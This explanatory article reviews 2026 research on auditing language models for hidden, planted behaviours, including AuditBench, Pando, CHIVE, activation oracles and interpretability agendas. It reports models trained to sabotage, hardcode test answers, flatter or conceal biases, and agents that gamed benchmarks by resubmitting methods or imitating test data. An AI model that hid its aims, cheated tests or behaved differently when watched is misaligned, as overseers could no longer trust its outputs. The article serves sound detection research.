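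Audits can catch a model that intends sabotage and doesn't hide it. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a person and an auditing agent five models to audit. The auditors identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so this result is weak evidence of how well audits would catch a model that hides its aims.

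### Fifty-six models with secrets

A single game can't show which tools generally help. AuditBench, released in February 2026, has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours appear in most conversations, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in particular settings, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, or writing code that returns the expected answers to test cases when the model can't solve the problem.

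For each behaviour, the researchers made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. One planting method used 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 documents that described the behaviour without demonstrating it, in fictional evaluations of a model called PRISM-4. During audits, every model's instructions identified it as PRISM-4.

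Models trained on documents initially confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%, according to the team's March 2026 summary of AuditBench. The researchers therefore used an automated attacker to collect confessions, and had a language model rewrite them without the revealing parts. One concealment method trained models to imitate the rewritten answers. The other also penalised the original confessions, and reduced the rates to about 2% for models trained on documents and 1% for those trained on conversations.

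The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. It can always chat with the target and write the target's instructions, and most configurations add one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent must narrow its findings to ten guesses. A language model compares these with the planted behaviour, and the run succeeds if any of the ten matches. The agent audited each target 16 times in each of 13 configurations, for a total of 11,648 runs.

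This scoring rule is generous, because an agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In a real audit, someone would have to check all ten guesses without an answer key. The rule can also be too strict, since Llama has quirks of its own and an agent gets no credit for finding one.

### Better prompts beat internal access

Three of the tools work because a chatbot is still a program that predicts text. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. User sampling has the model write the user's next message. Prefilling forces the model's answer to begin with chosen words. In the improved versions of these tools, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and gives the results to the agent.

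| What the agent had besides chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of the three tools, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
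| Answers from the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion's success rate averaged 58.0% but varied widely between models. It was 86.6% and 82.6% for the two groups trained on documents, and averaged only about 31% for the two groups trained on conversations. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar documents when completing text. An auditor of a real model can't assume its training data included such documents.

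Most tools that read or change the model's internals added little. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, five such tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any group. On the hardest targets, which learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, nine of the twelve added tools scored below chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

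Anthropic had found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning the earlier game. The two results are compatible, because the target in that game was also trained on synthetic documents, and this kind of training generally made AuditBench's models easier to audit.

### When an agent has the evidence and misses the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent by asking a language model whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

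Agents often don't use tools that would help them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion with the agent's own prompts, the agent never used it. When agents used prefilling, they often made the model begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. Much of the benefit of the improved tools therefore comes from having a program do what the agent neglects to do.

Noisy tools also take up the auditing agent's attention. Petri's summaries mostly concern dramatic scenarios such as opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. Models steered towards honesty were worse, because they often reported faults they didn't have.

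Even relevant evidence may not suggest the right hypothesis. For the model that cheats on test cases, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general coding questions and never tested for the cheating. Petri's summaries of another model, which becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, described this change directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

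Testing a tool by itself tends to overstate its value to an agent, because a judge that has been given the answer can easily recognise evidence for it, while an agent has to think of the answer first. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this gap may be smaller for agents stronger than Haiku 4.5.

Sometimes a tool gives the agent the hypothesis it was missing. On one version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. On the model that favours Anthropic researchers, user sampling led the target to write messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated staff of different AI companies, and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

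### When the model's own explanation is missing or false

Some apparent successes of interpretability may come from the model revealing its behaviour when asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues built the *Pando* benchmark (April 2026) to separate this effect from the contribution of the interpretability methods. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each copy learned a random rule that uses one to four of them. A third of the copies also learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third learned no explanation.

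GPT-5.1 received ten of a model's decisions, in most cases with the output of one tool, and proposed a rule that might explain them. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The table shows how often the predictions were correct.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
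| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, only the gradient methods gave a reliable benefit, of about 3 to 5 percentage points. These methods use the same kind of slope as attribution patching to measure how much the decision would change if a field changed slightly. With three example decisions instead of ten, relevance patching's lead grew to about 10 points.

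Zhong and colleagues found that whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only about 2% of the variation in logit-lens scores. The logit-lens scores depended mainly on which field was being scored, whether or not the model used it. A tool can therefore correctly show that a model represents a car's colour without showing whether colour affects the decision.

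The gains from looking inside are modest even here. A conventional program that knew the rules were decision trees but never looked inside the models reached 78.5% when the explanations were false, almost the same as relevance patching. Claude Code spent about 25 hours and $600 in computing credits trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. It gained another point or two and found no new source of information. However, nobody let the auditor choose its own test inputs, which a good investigator would do to tell two possible rules apart.

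### Activation oracles and counterfactual tests

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. An auditor can select part of a conversation and ask what the other model's activations represent there. The oracle answers in plain language, but its answer is a hypothesis and can be wrong.

Oracles were among the best internal tools in AuditBench. On the version sceptical of AI regulation, an oracle led to 14 successes in 16, compared with eight for a sparse autoencoder. But prefilling and text completion with a second model's prompts each led to 15. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an oracle's answers were sometimes too general or noisy to guide an investigation.

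*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) set a harder test by studying odd behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 flags unexpected behaviour. Claude then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

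One case involved this function, which Gemma 3 27B had to explain:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma incorrectly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When Claude renamed the inputs *a* and *b*, the error appeared in only one of 30. The original names had apparently led Gemma to treat 10 as the maximum.

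The researchers then used these experiments to test three interpretability tools: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free-form text. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. It could call a tool up to five times before answering.

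None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) by between −0.012 and +0.004 at every setting the team tried. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, and for a second target model. In most cases the tools' outputs mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

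This counts against reading activations but not against intervening on them, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering, which would come close to running the experiment that Claude had to predict. In practice an auditor can edit the prompt, and a complete investigation costs about $2. The tools would be most useful where no clean edit to the prompt exists, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested caused its answer. But their failure on easier cases is a reason to distrust them on these.

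The same study bears on Casper's argument that coming up with hypotheses is the main bottleneck. The researchers took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause for strange behaviour. They gave only a description of the behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training had ended before the cases were published. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Once somebody has noticed and described a behaviour, a language model may find it easy to list possible causes but harder to choose among them. AuditBench is different because its agent first has to discover that a behaviour exists. The guesses in this study also concerned causes in a prompt or in training, which are easier to name than an algorithm inside the network.

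Auditors can also ask the model itself about its behaviour. Training a model on CHIVE's experiments made it much better at predicting how edits would change its own answers, but a different model trained on the same data did just as well. The researchers found no sign that a model has private access to the causes of its behaviour.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Planting a behaviour in a model lets researchers check their findings against a known answer, but training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave conspicuous traces. When researchers trained a model to keep a secret word, for example, a successful way to uncover it was to look for concepts that were active just before the model began its answer but appeared nowhere in the conversation. This strategy would not reveal the cause of the mistake about randomNum, which is in the prompt and looks ordinary there.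 Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why the tools helped in earlier auditing games but not in their own tests.

Zhong's team argues that methods that do poorly on simple planted rules are unlikely to work in real audits. That is plausible, but planted rules can also be unusually hard for some tools. The sparse autoencoder in Pando was developed on Gemma before the training that planted the rules, so it may have lacked features for them.

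CHIVE's natural behaviours are also a selective sample, because each occurred in at least 30% of responses and filters removed cases without a clear cause. None of these benchmarks would include a model that conceals a rare habit acquired in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models future ones will resemble.

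### Joining the methods

These methods cover one another's weaknesses, since an agent can think of many explanations but can't prove any, and a verifier can prove a statement only after someone has supplied it. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda Barez set out in January 2026, connects several of these steps using a medical example.

Suppose a model advises against surgery for a 72-year-old patient, and the doctor asks why. A combined audit could work like this:

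1. An agent proposes rival hypotheses. The patient's age might lower the recommendation directly, or it might activate a general estimate of risk that also responds to other dangers.
2. A circuit search on this prompt finds the components that carry information about age towards the answer.
3. The agent writes cases that separate the hypotheses, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an old one with few. If the components respond strongly to the young patient, they probably represent risk.
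4. Patching those components checks whether they affect the recommendation, and the agent predicts the model's answers for new patients before seeing them.
5. A verifier tries to prove the surviving claim about any part that is small enough.

Choosing the wrong hypothesis would do harm here, because someone who removed the components to correct an age bias could also remove the model's legitimate assessment of risk.

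| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent proposes explanations of behaviour | Demonstrated | CHIVE, on models with up to 397 billion parameters |
| Circuit search narrows the components | Shown only on small models | Short tasks, in models with up to 8 billion parameters |
| Interventions test the role of a whole circuit | Shown only on small models | Name completion, and HyVE's tests on small circuits |
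| Held-out predictions test an explanation of behaviour | Demonstrated | Prompt edits with measured results |
| A verifier proves a claim about a circuit | Shown only on small models | Image classifiers, and a specially modified transformer the size of GPT-2 Small |
| One system carries out the whole sequence | Proposed | Barez's agenda covers the sequence except for the formal proof |

The demonstrated links concern behaviour, and those that reach inside the network work only on small models or short tasks. Anthropic intervened on a large model, Sonnet 4.5, but adjusted a single direction without identifying a circuit. The first two rows are the hardest to link because an agent may find a habit that develops over a long conversation, while most circuit searches explain one token.

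To show what the whole model will do, a proof about one part also needs an assumption about the rest. Suppose a verifier proves that a circuit always favours the safe action by a margin of at least 4, and the components outside the circuit can shift the margin by up to r. The model is certain to choose the safe action only if r is less than 4. Nobody can currently bound r usefully for a large model, so such a proof would support a hypothesis about the circuit without guaranteeing the model's behaviour.

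Barez uses "verification" in a weaker sense, to mean checking that a correction worked. In the agenda, a second model reads the target's activations and answers questions such as "Is hair color influencing the decision?" A program adjusts the target's weights until the answer is "No", and the same second model then examines new cases. This check isn't independent, because the adjustment could lead the target to produce activations that the second model misinterprets. A better test would be to change a patient's hair colour and see whether the target's recommendation changes. The agenda also calls for testing whether interventions have the predicted effects.

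Agents may also learn to satisfy the test instead of its purpose. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which AI agents tried to improve the alignment of other models. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark. These agents weren't auditors, but an auditing agent trying to raise its score would have similar opportunities. A separate program should therefore hold the final test cases and record each prediction before revealing the result.

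### How much understanding to aim for

Nanda, Smith and colleagues want more interpretability researchers who share their goals to take a pragmatic approach. They see work towards a complete account of a network as one bet among several, though they don't say it should stop. They propose choosing a concrete safety problem, measuring progress on a task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or steering. Their main example is Sonnet 4.5, where a direction from one pair of prompts worked better than sparse autoencoders, although researchers understood little about what was happening inside the model.

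The team also draws on its own disappointing results. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduce activations, but found it hard to say how useful a smaller error was. It learned more from practical tasks, such as testing whether classifiers built on sparse features generalized better to unfamiliar data, which they mostly didn't. The team still considers sparse autoencoders good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

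Complete reverse-engineering seems out of reach for several reasons. Backup components obscure the results of interventions, sparse features leave persistent errors, and current models work through long chains of reasoning and calls to outside tools. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* adds that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp.

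Practical tasks can also mislead. The team itself warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. One critic, replying to the same post by Smith and colleagues, objected that major scientific discoveries rarely come from people who can say in advance how their work will be useful.

Leo Gao argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives an incomplete and sometimes misleading picture. Mechanistic understanding would be like using a proper debugger, and would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. Knowing why a safety method works also makes it easier to predict when it will fail on a different kind of model.

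Gao's evidence of progress is a method that trains new models with sparse connections. In these models, a behaviour about as complex as name completion needs only around half a dozen neurons and attention channels, while the 2022 name-completion circuit had 26 heads with 64 channels each. But the new models were built to be readable, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone can simplify an existing one. Gao also says that every current technique scores zero on the strictest available measures, and treats this as room for improvement.

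A commenter on Gao's post replied that full understanding is probably impossible even for one question. To be certain of an answer, a researcher would have to know the whole model well enough to rule out any hidden structure that overturns it. The commenter saw little difference between the ambitious and pragmatic approaches if researchers settle for a well-supported answer instead. Both sides want some of each kind of work, and they differ mainly on which kind the next researcher should do.

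The benchmarks support the pragmatic side on how to find a planted behaviour today, since varied prompts beat every internal tool in AuditBench. They are weaker evidence about a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. Prompts alone may never expose such a model, and with Sonnet 4.5 researchers had to change the activations to do so.
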